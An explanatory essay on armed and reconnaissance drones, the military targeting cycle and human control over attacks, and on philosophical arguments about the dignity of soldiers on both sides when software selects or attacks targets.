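# Autonomous reconnaissance and combat drones, soldierly dignity and human control of targeting

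## Drones, the targeting cycle and the idea of soldierly dignity

A military drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. A pilot on the ground may steer it by radio, or it may follow a programmed route, and most drones now do some of both. Armed forces long used drones mainly for reconnaissance. Since the early 2000s they have also used them to kill, and software has increasingly taken over the work between spotting a target and attacking it. The software picks a vehicle out of a video image, follows it along a road and proposes it as a target. In some weapons it also starts the attack, without anyone approving that particular strike.

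Grünwald and Kehl (2020) sum up the dispute over autonomous weapons in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a technology assessment for the German parliament. Supporters expect more precise attacks and fewer civilian deaths, while critics doubt that anyone may leave a decision over life and death to a machine. Governments have argued about this in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026, as Anews reported, they gave their experts two more years and left open whether any new rules would be binding.

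People debating autonomous drones discuss soldiers less often than civilians, although the drones affect soldiers first. A soldier used to judge whether to fire and had to answer for that decision afterwards, and the target was usually another soldier. *Soldierly dignity*, which is at stake for both, is the standing of a soldier as a person who judges and answers for acts of force, and whom nobody may treat as a mere instrument or object.

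### Kinds of drone

A reconnaissance drone carries cameras, radar or radio receivers but no weapon. It is still part of targeting, because others often aim weapons using the images it sends. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, began flying the Israeli Heron for reconnaissance in 2010.

Remotely piloted armed drones release missiles or bombs and then return. Enemark (2023), in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, defines armed drones as reusable and recoverable aircraft. The best-known class flies at 10 to 15 kilometres and stays airborne for one or two days. It was first used in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001, according to Grünwald and Kehl. Its crew sits in a ground station, which may be on another continent.

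A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then dives and explodes. The Israeli Harpy, a 1990s design, searches a set area for radar signals, locates the transmitter and flies into it. As Grübel and Müller describe the American Switchblade in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (roughly, "Responsible use of artificial intelligence"), a person sets the area and the target beforehand and can watch the attack on a display and intervene, but the munition identifies and attacks the object by itself. The cheap drones that pilots in Ukraine steer into their targets through video goggles are also destroyed in the attack, though the simplest ones do not search for targets themselves.

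The last type is the drone that flies alongside a crewed aircraft, known as a "loyal wingman". *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) describes the plan for the Future Combat Air System, a European programme in which uncrewed "remote carriers" would protect the pilot of a jet and support reconnaissance and combat missions. The pilot, who may be under fire, has only a few seconds of attention to give the drones, while a ground crew can look again and call in a colleague.

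### What software does and what people do

An armed drone's mission involves many separate tasks, which engineers can automate one at a time. Grünwald and Kehl list searching sensor data for possible targets, identifying, tracking and prioritising them, timing the attack and steering the final approach. Flying the drone is another such task. In 2020, when they wrote, the autonomy of even advanced armed drones was usually limited to flight control, navigation, reconnaissance and an automatic return after loss of the radio link, and a person fired the weapon by remote control. Recent wars have cast doubt on whether this is still true.

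One machine can therefore be automatic in some respects and manual in others. Bernhard Koch, an ethicist at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, made this point in *Of Men and Machines* (2014) about the armed drones that Germany then wanted to buy. They could take off and land by themselves. Operators only monitored many of the onboard processes and did not monitor some at all. The reasons are partly technical. Open air holds few obstacles, so flying is much easier to automate than telling a missile launcher from a lorry. A wrong identification can also do more harm than a bad landing, because it can kill a family rather than wreck an aircraft. A drone that flies, searches or tracks by itself while a person approves each attack is a *partly automated drone*.

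Three standard labels describe human control over the attack itself. A person is *in the loop* if each attack needs that person's approval, *on the loop* if he or she can only stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead, and *out of the loop* if he or she can do neither once someone has activated the weapon. The labels are handy, but Grünwald and Kehl object that "human in the loop" is far too coarse to settle who is the author of an attack and who is responsible for it. The term covers both an analyst with twenty minutes and three sensors and one with eight seconds and a green box on a screen.

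An army has two military reasons to move people further out of the targeting cycle. A weapon that needs no operator needs no radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it loses no time to data transmission or human reaction. Some ship and base defences already work this way. Systems such as the American Phalanx detect incoming missiles by radar, classify them and fire, in principle with no human action after activation. Few people object to this, since a missile has no rights and cannot surrender. The problems arise when such systems are used against people, or against objects with people in or around them.

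In wording adopted in 2012 and reproduced by FAS, the US Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on function, so the weapon need not use artificial intelligence or look like a robot. The person who launches it may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. Grübel and Müller report that Germany's defence ministry calls a weapon *automated* if it runs through if-then commands programmed by people, and *autonomous* only if it perceives its surroundings, assesses them, acts and learns from the result. The Harpy follows something close to a single if-then rule: if a radar transmits in this area, dive on it. It is autonomous under the American definition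 but seems only automated under the German one, so whether a ban on "autonomous" weapons covered it would depend on the definition used. Grünwald and Kehl observe that states tend to favour definitions that suit their interests.

Software that never controls a weapon can also complicate human control of targeting. A *decision-support system* proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides. If such a system picks the targets, ranks them and suggests the munition, the drone's manual trigger may be the least important part of the arrangement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that tighter wording is enough, and says that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" weapons with "operator-supervised"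 and "lethal autonomous" ones. For soldiers, CSIS's approach seems better, because whether a person exercises judgement depends on everything that happens in the chain before the trigger is pulled.

### The targeting cycle and a village

The *targeting cycle* is the sequence of steps from setting aims, through finding, identifying, approving and attacking a target, to assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases: the commander's intent and guidance, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Planners use this slower process for targets they know about in advance. Targets that turn up during operations go through a faster sequence: *find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess*.

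In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to move its helicopters up a valley, but enemy air defences block the route. A reconnaissance drone searches the valley. At 6:20 a.m., its recognition software marks an object as a probable anti-aircraft missile launcher. The object is under some trees, 200 metres from the last houses of a village.

By then people have already made many decisions. The North Atlantic Council, made up of member governments, has approved the broad sets of targets that the force may attack, including air defences. The joint commander has set objectives and said who may approve which attacks. *Rules of engagement*, the orders that say when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, are in force. Staff have drawn up a no-strike list that includes the village clinic. An automated drone also requires less visible decisions about where the software should search, which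 objects it should recognise, and how high an object's score must be before a mark appears on the screen. That score threshold, set by an engineer or staff officer who may never hear of the village, would fit among NATO's "target selection standards", which are criteria of accuracy, timeliness, size and movement for detecting targets.

In the find stage, an analyst looks at an object the software has marked and decides whether it deserves more attention and whether the drone should leave its planned route. If the software has missed a second vehicle in a barn, the analyst may never get to decide anything about it.

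In the **fix** stage, intelligence staff work out exact coordinates, compare data from other sensors, make a first assessment of risk and estimate how long the opportunity will last. Suppose another aircraft picked up a radar in the valley overnight but could place it only to within a kilometre. The staff need what NATO calls positive identification, a reasonable certainty about both the function and the location of the object, because a truck for drilling wells also has a long mast that folds down over the cab. The software's score is one piece of evidence, and a person has to decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

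In the track phase, the drone keeps its camera on the vehicle, which software does well. The analyst watches for details the software is not programmed to detect, such as two men in uniform sleeping beside the vehicle or a woman taking goats past at a quarter to seven. NATO calls the habits of civilians in the area the "pattern of life", and recording it takes time that the staff may feel they do not have.

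**Target.** A commander who holds *target engagement authority* gives final approval at this stage. Specialists estimate the likely damage to the surroundings. A legal adviser comments on *distinction*, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and on *proportionality*, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The commander makes the decision with the adviser's input, and the damage estimate should, in NATO's words, "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". This stage also includes choosing the weapon, its direction and the time of the strike. The commander picks a loitering munition with a small warhead and wants it to strike before the children leave for school.

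In the engage stage, a crew launches the munition and watches its video. If what looked like a mast turns out to be a drill, or many villagers arrive with the goats, the crew should call off the attack. NATO places that duty on those who carry out the attack as well as on the commander who approved it. The technology limits how long they can do this. If jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre, *terminal guidance*, software that steers a drone onto its target in the last stretch of flight, may take over, and then nobody can call off the attack.

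**Exploit and assess.** The helicopters fly while the gap is open. Analysts establish what the munition hit, whether it harmed civilians and whether a second attack is necessary. NATO also wants formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them. If the vehicle was a drilling truck, any inquiry will have to start with those records.

In this version a person is in the loop. With the person on the loop, the system would assign a munition to the vehicle by itself, and the commander would have perhaps thirty seconds to object. With the person out of the loop, someone would launch a Harpy-like weapon over the valley at dawn with a radar signature stored in its memory. The commander would still exercise judgement in that last version, but it would be earlier and vaguer, covering a whole valley for a whole morning before anyone had seen the goats.

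The village case is also more orderly than much of war. NATO exempts close combat from these procedures and has a separate category, "combat engagement", for attacks too immediate for either version of the cycle. A drone pilot in a cellar near the front who sees a soldier run across a field has no legal adviser with him. He still has a duty to distinguish, but he must make the judgement without most of the people who share it in the village case.

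### Soldierly dignity

At least half a dozen people took part in the attack near the village, and NATO says that individuals at all levels are responsible. Software that does part of each person's job makes it easier for each of them to think that the real decision was made elsewhere. Bernhard Koch regards this as the true problem. He argues that a weapon never "decides" anything in the strict sense, and that the question is whether to allow machines that make it so unclear who decided what that people come to believe the machine decided.

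"Soldierly dignity" is an uncommon phrase with no agreed definition. Philosophers and lawyers mostly write about human dignity, which soldiers have like everyone else. The narrower term is useful because it connects three concerns that are usually discussed in separate literatures.

One idea of soldierly dignity treats the soldier as a responsible agent. Wolfgang Koch, who works on defence systems at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, takes "responsible" literally, as being liable to respond to questions about what one has done, as before a judge. Only "somebody" can do that, never "something". He adds that responsibility takes more than legal accountability. It also requires the ability to act freely and the will to act well even where rules are missing or contradict each other. Grübel and Müller describe the difficulty for a soldier who thinks the machine is wrong but knows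 that people make mistakes too, and who needs steady enough judgement to go against it. In the village example, that soldier is the analyst who sees a drill where the screen shows the label "launcher". If the display, time pressure or the chain of command makes it practically impossible for her to say so, she loses some of her dignity as a responsible agent, even if the label was right.

Professional honour and ethos, by contrast, concern what sort of person a soldier ought to be. Wolfgang Koch draws on the old virtues of prudence, justice, bravery and temperance, and on the Prussian theorist of war Clausewitz, who set the "courage of responsibility" beside courage in the face of danger. NATO mentions in a footnote that some member nations recognise a principle of "Honour", which requires a degree of fairness and mutual respect between opposing forces. Honour has gone somewhat out of fashion,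 and *Risks, Robots, and the Honorableness of the Military Profession* cites both Peter Berger's essay on the obsolescence of the concept and a later book defending it. Drones challenge honour mainly by reducing the risk to soldiers. Bernhard Koch asks whether soldiers may shift every danger away from themselves or are the very people society calls on to bear it. He also accepts that soldiers who come to the aid of innocent people have not forfeited their own claim to protection. Grübel and Müller go further and hold that politicians have a moral duty to use artificial intelligence where it protects the troops.

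Soldierly dignity also includes the respect owed to enemy soldiers. The two men asleep beside the launcher are lawful targets if it is a launcher, but they are still persons. The law protects them once they are *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and it forbids weapons that cause needless suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether an attack wrongs them in some further way if no human being has judged their particular case. The question belongs under soldierly dignity because, if soldiers count as persons who judge and answer for their actions, enemy soldiers do too.

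A drone can satisfy one of these concerns but not another. A drone operator in an air-conditioned room may be more careful than a frightened infantryman and still feel, or hear from others, that there is little honour in the work. Long observation by drone could help an army notice that an enemy is trying to surrender, without risk to its own people. A fully automatic weapon might spare the side using it both danger and a bad conscience, but leave no person exercising judgement. Anyone who argues that a drone is good or bad "for dignity" therefore has to specify whose dignity they mean and in which respect.

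The German army has built a leadership doctrine around the first of these concerns. *Innere Führung*, literally "inner leadership", took shape with the founding of the Bundeswehr in the 1950s, after the Nazi dictatorship and the Second World War. Its ideal is the "citizen in uniform", a soldier who remains bound by the values of the constitution while under arms. Grübel and Müller (Markus Grübel wrote as a member of the German parliament) place respect for human dignity at the core of the doctrine and say it should govern, among other things, how soldiers treat enemy combatants. Soldiers take classes in moral judgement, most of them taught by military chaplains, though not as religious instruction. Grübel and Müller consider AI in weapons compatible with Innere Führung if people keep responsibility and control, but they concede that loitering munitions show how hard it can be to tell when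 this condition is met.

Wolf von Baudissin (1907–1993), the main architect of the doctrine, saw the danger in general terms long before such drones existed. In a 1969 collection quoted by Wolfgang Koch, he wrote that the more lethal and far-reaching weapons become, the more the people behind them need to know what they are doing. He warned that without a commitment to morality the soldier threatens to become "a mere functionary of violence and a manager". Armed forces that always put the goal above human beings, he added, will become a danger.

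Baudissin welcomed automation in 1957, so it would be a mistake to cite him as an opponent of it. He hoped it would return human intelligence and labour to work fit for human beings. Koch, who helps to design such systems, relies on that passage to argue that soldiers are free to judge when machines take over the routine work. But Baudissin was writing about the automation of his own day, and he could not have known what happens to an analyst's judgement after a machine has placed 400 correct marks on a screen. His hope and his fear are both predictions about how people will behave when machines do more of the work. Arguments about dignity can explain why it matters whether those predictions are right, but testing them takes evidence from engineering, experiments, wars and the soldiers themselves.

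That evidence is meant to help answer three questions. Can armed forces use partly or fully automated drones responsibly at all, given what they owe to soldiers on both sides and to the people in the village? How can people keep control of the targeting cycle when software does most of the finding and some of the choosing? And which technical conditions, such as what the display shows, the time available before an attack and a working way to call it off, would let the analyst and the commander judge what they are doing and answer for it?

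## Philosophical arguments about the soldier who uses the drone and the soldier it attacks

Most philosophers who object to autonomous weapons are concerned for the people the weapons kill. A smaller group thinks the soldiers who use the weapons are harmed first. Both groups usually grant, at least for the sake of argument, that software may one day tell soldiers from civilians as well as a person can. If it cannot, the duty of distinction already rules out many uses without any appeal to dignity. Dignity matters most when the machine attacks only lawful targets and something still seems wrong.

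### Judgement at machine speed

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that handing hard moral decisions to machines violates the dignity of the living rather than the dead. His argument has three premises:

1. Human dignity includes the chance to think about important matters and to act on the result.
2. Few matters are more important than whether to kill someone, and deciding it often means weighing values that conflict.
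3. Armies that use autonomous weapons hand this weighing to software, which works too fast for people to follow.

He concludes that such armies diminish the people who would otherwise have done the judging.

On this account, speed harms a commander's judgement in two ways. People form judgement by reflecting on what they and others have done, and a commander who once approved a strike on a drilling truck will look more carefully at the next folded mast. If software handles such cases in fractions of a second, she never gets that experience to reflect on. Speed also stops her using the judgement she already has, because she cannot notice in time that circumstances have changed and she should step in. She can read the data logs afterwards, but Saxon thinks that by then the meaning of the decision is lost.

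People already let machines fly airliners, and a spacecraft has flown past Pluto under the control of its own program. Saxon replies that an autopilot follows mechanical rules about such things as altitude, whereas a weapon would have to apply complex and sometimes contradictory principles. This reply works for proportionality, where somebody has to weigh harm to a village against the military value of a helicopter route. It works less well for the Harpy, a munition that follows a rule as mechanical as any autopilot's. If anyone weighs the harm a Harpy may do, they do so before launch. The user gives up judgement only if he launches it without thinking about who might be near the radar.

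Not all autonomous weapons are fast. A munition that circles for hours could give a person plenty of time to look and think, while a commander with eight seconds to approve a strike has almost none. Saxon's objection to speed therefore applies to any hurried attack, whether a person or a program picks the target.

A soldier may also have good reason to distrust his own judgement. Saxon cites a suggestion by Dan Zupan, a writer on the ethics of war, that soldiers who suspend their private judgement of other people in battle may be showing "moral humility", because they admit they could be mistaken. If an analyst accepts the software's label because she has been awake for nineteen hours, that does not obviously make her less of a person.

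Saxon admits that keeping these decisions with soldiers may lead to more deaths. He answers with a claim by Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, that dignity must sometimes take precedence over other rights, including the right to life. But the people who die may not be the people whose dignity the rule protects. A commander might keep her standing as a judge of hard cases while a private or a goatherd dies because she judged worse than the software would have. People may give up some of their own safety for the sake of their own dignity, but it is much less clear that they may give up someone else's safety for it. Saxon allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, so his conclusion amounts to a strong presumption against delegating these decisions to software.

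### The freedom to hold fire

During the Spanish Civil War George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was a fellow creature and could not simply be a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several stories of this kind, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use them to support the following argument:

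1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to.
2. The freedom to hold fire when one could lawfully shoot is part of human dignity, both for the soldier who has it and for the enemy who can hope to benefit from it.
3. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it detects, with nobody able to intervene, removes this freedom.

Using such a weapon would then offend against dignity even if it never broke the law.

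Shany and Shereshevsky borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. They argue that a soldier who can refuse to pull the trigger is more than an instrument, and that an enemy who faces such a soldier can believe his fate is not yet decided. They also fear that the cumulative effect of weapons that always used all the permitted force could be a far bloodier war without a single violation. The law of war treats violence as a compromise with bad circumstances and relies on people using less of it than they are allowed to.

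Saxon gives older examples of restraint. At Fredericksburg in December 1862, Confederate troops beat back the Union army and then declined to attack its weakened divisions. One of their officers later explained that they had not wanted more bloodshed. In 1871, a Prussian officer outside Paris had instructions to have his men shoot at angry civilians as a last resort. He chose instead to go out and hit a few people with the flat of his sabre.

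Defenders of human control often appeal to compassion, and their opponents reply that soldiers also hate. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that stress and anger in combat do far more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion itself sometimes leads to bad outcomes. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this dispute by valuing a soldier's ability to choose, even if he holds fire on a whim. This protects their argument from evidence about emotions but makes it less appealing, because such a soldier may spare an enemy who looks like his brother and shoot one who does not.

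Soldiers also have less freedom to hold fire than the stories suggest. The law of war did not require Orwell to fire, but an officer could have ordered him to, and armies punish disobedience. Shany and Shereshevsky place the choice with both the soldier and others in the chain of command, so much of it belongs to commanders. A commander can exercise this choice by not launching an autonomous munition, but she cannot exercise it after launch, when someone like Orwell's man with the trousers appears.

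The claim that an autonomous weapon will always attack when the law allows assumes that people will set it up that way. Engineers could program tighter limits than the law requires, for example by restricting it to launchers and forbidding attacks within 300 metres of a house. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon which imitated human restraint would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They add that mercy programmed in advance would still follow a script. An enemy soldier might well prefer scripted mercy because it is more dependable than human mercy. He would still lose something, because programmers would not anticipate details that can move a human soldier to hold fire, such as the sight of an enemy holding up his trousers as he runs.

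Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. They claim only to have raised the standard that defenders of autonomous weapons must meet, and that claim seems right. The freedom to hold fire is valuable, but few people would keep it if that meant a thousand avoidable deaths.

### Virtue and skill

Shannon Vallor and Christian Enemark have argued that automation erodes military virtue and skill. The reasoning, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people acquire prudence and courage by practising them, much as they learn a craft, and lose them through disuse. If software takes over the tasks that give soldiers this practice, they will lack these qualities when they need them, for example if the software fails.

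Ordinary perception could also suffer. A former US Army intelligence specialist told Saxon that soldiers can enter a place and get a feeling about it that is often correct. They presumably acquire that sense by being in many such places. In the village, the analyst recognises a drill because she has looked at hundreds of masts. If software checks the masts for her successor, he may not know what to object to, even if he has the same post and the same right to object.

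How far this worry about lost skill goes depends on which tasks an army automates. Keeping a drone level in a crosswind does not teach soldiers to make just decisions. Sorting images is also dull, but analysts may learn to judge images by doing it, so an army that automates it could remove a form of training without realizing it. Exercises might replace some of that practice. Whether skill declines, and how quickly, is an empirical question that philosophical analysis cannot settle.

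A deeper objection to the argument from virtue is that armies do not fight to improve their soldiers. Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines machines that distinguish soldiers from civilians better than well-disciplined troops can. In that case, he writes, "human moral virtue must take a back seat to inhuman technological excellence." Similarly, Bernhard Koch (2022), in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, observes that most people would presumably rather have a robot take out their appendix if robots had the better record. An army that kept a deadlier method so that its officers could practise prudence would be treating the victims as a means of training. The argument from virtue is therefore weaker as a case against automation than as a case for leaving soldiers enough real decisions to stay capable of making them.

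### Safety, relief and machines without fear

The case for automation starts from commanders' duty not to expose their own troops to lethal danger without good reason. If a drone can do the job as well, a commander has no good reason to send a soldier, so she ought to send the drone. Grübel and Müller's case for using artificial intelligence to protect the troops relies on the same reasoning. Even Saxon sees a certain arrogance in telling soldiers they may not have weapons that would keep them safer.

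The duty to protect soldiers is a strong argument, but it supports drones more than autonomy. A crew in a distant ground station is already out of danger, and letting software choose the target makes it no safer. Autonomy adds protection only where remote control is itself risky or fails, for example because of jamming. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), adds that long-range drones depend on communication satellites, which would be among the first targets in a war between major powers. If the enemy jams every remotely piloted drone, the alternative to an autonomous munition may be sending a platoon on foot, and the duty to protect soldiers then counts in favour of autonomy.

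The duty to protect one's own soldiers still competes with other duties. Sparrow cites Paul Kahn's argument that an army that intervenes to rescue foreigners but shifts the danger from its own soldiers onto them values their lives less than the purpose of the intervention implies. Governments that expect no casualties may also go to war more readily. Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, finds this last objection the most persuasive, but he points out that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

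A second benefit is relief from routine. Sparrow notes that flying Predator and Reaper drones is extremely boring most of the time, and that tired pilots cause many of the accidents. This is a good reason to automate take-off, cruising and landing, and it fits Baudissin's hope that machines would free people for work worthy of them. It is not a reason to automate the decision to attack, because that decision is not routine.

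Saxon considers a more ambitious kind of relief, in which autonomous weapons might spare soldiers decisions where every option is bad, along with the memories and moral injury that follow. He answers that dignity is more than the absence of suffering. Soldiers who have lain awake over such decisions may find that answer too easy. But if a soldier is spared the decision, either someone else has made it beforehand in general terms or nobody has made it.

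The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes furthest in defending autonomous weapons. Sparrow reports his view that they could one day behave better than soldiers. Armies could design them to take greater risks before firing, he argues, because a machine need not protect itself. They would also have better sensors, combine information faster, lack human cognitive biases and feel neither fear nor anger. Arkin compares them with how soldiers actually behave, and he has used data on the attitudes and conduct of American troops in Iraq to argue that this standard is low. Saxon is critical of autonomous weapons, but he quotes a soldier's memory of the Somme that supports Arkin's argument. The soldier recalled that some Germans were leaving their trenches with their hands up, and that the attackers, full of fear and hatred, felt they had to kill them anyway.

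Sparrow doubts that machines could make the necessary distinctions in most places. They would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and an enemy tank from a disused one in a playground with children on it. Computer vision has improved since he wrote, so it would be unwise to rely much on the umbrella example. A badly wounded soldier is a harder case, because he can look exactly like one lying in ambush, and the two differ in what they intend and are able to do. Sparrow concedes that the problem shrinks when armies confine the weapons to a marked-out area and to targets such as submarines, aircraft or air defences, and that machines might even outperform people there. The launcher in the valley could be a suitable target if there were no village nearby.

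He also rejects Arkin's standard. Someone who kills two civilians through malice or negligence for every ten combatants, he argues, could not excuse it by pointing out that others usually kill three. Soldiers are able and free to comply fully with the rules, so one may demand that they do, even if they seldom manage it. The comparison is not quite fair to Arkin, because honest mistakes differ from malice, and a commander who sends exhausted conscripts into a village also knows in advance that some of them will make mistakes. If a machine made fewer, that would be a serious reason to use it, though perhaps not a decisive one.

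Arkin's claim is also weak because fear and anger can still affect the people who set the software's search area and score threshold. An angry commander can lower that threshold, and the change may reach every munition at once, with no soldier in between who might hesitate. Many of the advantages Arkin lists, such as better sensors and faster comparison of data, would also help a person who approves each attack.

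### Death by algorithm

Peter Asaro, a leader of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Heyns are the best-known advocates of the soldier under attack. Their argument, which they develop with different emphases, runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary, and an affront to his dignity, unless someone has judged that there is sufficient reason to kill him.
2. Only a being that can reason and can grasp what a human life is worth is able to make that judgement.
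3. Software cannot do either.

A weapon that selects and kills people by itself would then affront their dignity, however accurate it is. Shany and Shereshevsky quote Asaro as saying that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." Heyns, whom Heller quotes, calls the machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and demands that a human being decide each case afresh.

Saxon replies that combatants have never owed their targets a reason. The law lets a soldier ambush an enemy patrol without explaining himself, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack are unlikely to learn the reasoning behind it. In his view, dignity depends on how and why people are treated a certain way, regardless of who or what is treating them. He also thinks that Asaro confuses losing one's life with losing one's dignity, which people can lose while still alive. In one German camp on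 the eastern front, for example, conditions were so terrible that Soviet prisoners asked in writing to be shot.

For legal support, Saxon cites a 2001 ruling by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that murder is not in itself an "outrage upon personal dignity". But the judges were distinguishing one crime from another and did not have to decide whether a killer must be human. Saxon himself also cites a 2006 judgment of the German constitutional court that calls life the vital basis of human dignity. On that view, a German state that violates the right to life also violates dignity.

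Saxon is right that nobody owes an enemy an explanation, but a person can have a reason without giving it. In his example, there was reasoning behind the attack, although the civilians do not know it. Asaro's argument can still hold if it requires only that somebody has judged the case, whether or not the target ever hears about it.

Heller argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, the decision to kill was made by the people who determined what kinds of individuals and objects it would attack. The weapon only carries out rules that people wrote, he says, and critics who claim that it decides are treating it as a person. He adds that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions, and that decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists.

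Heller's point about decisions is correct, but it does not settle what someone must decide. The people he has in mind decided about kinds of target, while Heyns wants someone to decide about each particular person at the time of the attack. Ordinary warfare often does not meet Heyns's requirement either. Sparrow observes that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably does not know whom she will kill, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If attackers must make a fresh judgement about each victim, much of what armies have done for a century was wrong.

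Some critics might accept that. Sparrow notes that many people do feel uneasy about mines and anonymous killing from far away. But Bernhard Koch warns that anyone who condemns autonomous weapons for reducing people to "data points" will be told that other military systems do the same. To be consistent, the critic would have to condemn those systems too, and armed forces that believe they have used them successfully are unlikely to agree.

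Koch nevertheless defends a version of the argument. He thinks whoever kills must at least be aware of killing a human being, someone who, like the killer, is conscious and knows that there is a world. A machine without consciousness cannot meet this condition. He writes in a footnote that, for the machine, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. In his view, the wrong is using a technology that bypasses the recognition one human being owes another.

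Much depends on who counts as the killer. The recognition is missing if the killer is the weapon, but the commander who launched it may know that a radar has a crew and that the crew will die. Koch concedes that his argument probably has a weak basis and relies on an intuition that not everyone shares. He also allows that precise autonomous weapons might spare soldiers the long and degrading deaths that cruder weapons have caused. He advises campaigners for a ban to give weight to other arguments, especially the security risks.

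Finally, he suggests that people who hand killing over to algorithms may undermine their own moral foundations and so act without dignity themselves. To the objection that recognition of the enemy plays little part in conventional war either, he answers that this would make Innere Führung obsolete, since the doctrine asks soldiers to think about dignity. His answer does not show that autonomous weapons are worse than artillery, but it does explain why an army with such a doctrine cannot treat the comparison with artillery as settling the matter.

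### Respect between enemies

Sparrow looks for a firmer basis in the work of the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, a person who intentionally does something to another must treat him as a subject, and the act must express an attitude towards him personally. A soldier who considers whether the figure ahead is a civilian, and would hold fire if so, treats that person as someone with rights. When software selects the target, this relation between people seems to be missing, because in a sense nobody decides whether the target lives or dies.

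Sparrow then raises an obvious difficulty for his own argument. If the weapon is only a tool, the relation exists between the officer who launches it and the people she means to kill, as it does with a cruise missile. Emphasizing the machine's "autonomy" makes this harder to believe, and some philosophers think such autonomy opens a responsibility gap. But Sparrow grants that many weapons in development have no agency of their own and only transmit their users' intentions.

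So Sparrow argues instead that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy, for example, causes him no suffering, but most people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. Opinion surveys show that many people feel the same kind of revulsion at the idea of robots being allowed to kill. Sparrow infers that using such a weapon against an enemy expresses disrespect for his humanity, and that this justifies working for a ban.

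The comparison with cruise missiles does not defeat the argument that convention makes autonomous weapons disrespectful, since conventions need not be consistent. But the argument then depends on what people happen to feel. If the public got used to autonomous weapons, the disrespect would fade and the objection would weaken. Survey respondents may also be picturing robots from films rather than a munition that homes in on radars. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics would like. He replies that views about chemical weapons changed too, and that people now think the ban on them recognized something that was true all along.

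Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), focus more on which argument opponents should put first than on the foundations of respect. Campaigners had mostly argued that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from combatants, an approach that had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer object that better technology may make this argument obsolete, and that it implies autonomous weapons are acceptable as long as they kill only combatants, for instance at sea or in an area without civilians. They reject that implication because combatants have human dignity too. They cite Germany's constitution, which declares dignity inviolable, and take this to forbid treating people as objects.

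Some philosophers, following Asaro, argue that a death nobody meaningfully intended is arbitrary, so it matters whether a person or a machine killed the soldier, even though he is dead either way. They care even more about the society that does the killing. If no soldier carries the burden of having killed, citizens may lose touch with what their army does and with basic humanitarian norms.

Rosert and Sauer's best point is about combatants, and it belongs at the centre of any account of soldierly dignity. The principle of distinction does not protect the two men asleep beside the launcher. If the manner of their deaths could wrong them, only an argument about respect can explain why. Rosert and Sauer are less convincing when they recommend appealing to dignity because it provokes a visceral response. They cite a poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to artificial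 intelligence. That response may make dignity a good slogan, but it does not help with Koch's worry about data points, which they leave unanswered.

### When dignity favours the machine

Leonard Kahn accepts that autonomous weapons can threaten dignity but denies that they always do so on balance. He imagines Gamma, an officer fighting a just war, who must take an important position. The only available company would probably attack civilians, but Gamma also has autonomous weapons that reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks Gamma may use the weapons, and must use them if taking the position would also stop large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians. In a further variation, Gamma has a second, disciplined company, but the weapons are more accurate than its soldiers. Kahn thinks Gamma must normally use the weapons even then.

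Kahn addresses the enemy's dignity by comparing two ways of clearing a building of rats. Sending in a lethal robot seems fine for rats, which is why sending one against people may express contempt for them. He then distinguishes basic dignity, which concerns the most fundamental abilities to live a self-directed life, from non-basic dignity. Exposing civilians to avoidable attack violates their basic dignity. Expressing contempt for combatants probably violates only their non-basic dignity, since contempt by itself does not stop them living as human beings. Kahn gives basic dignity priority when the two conflict.

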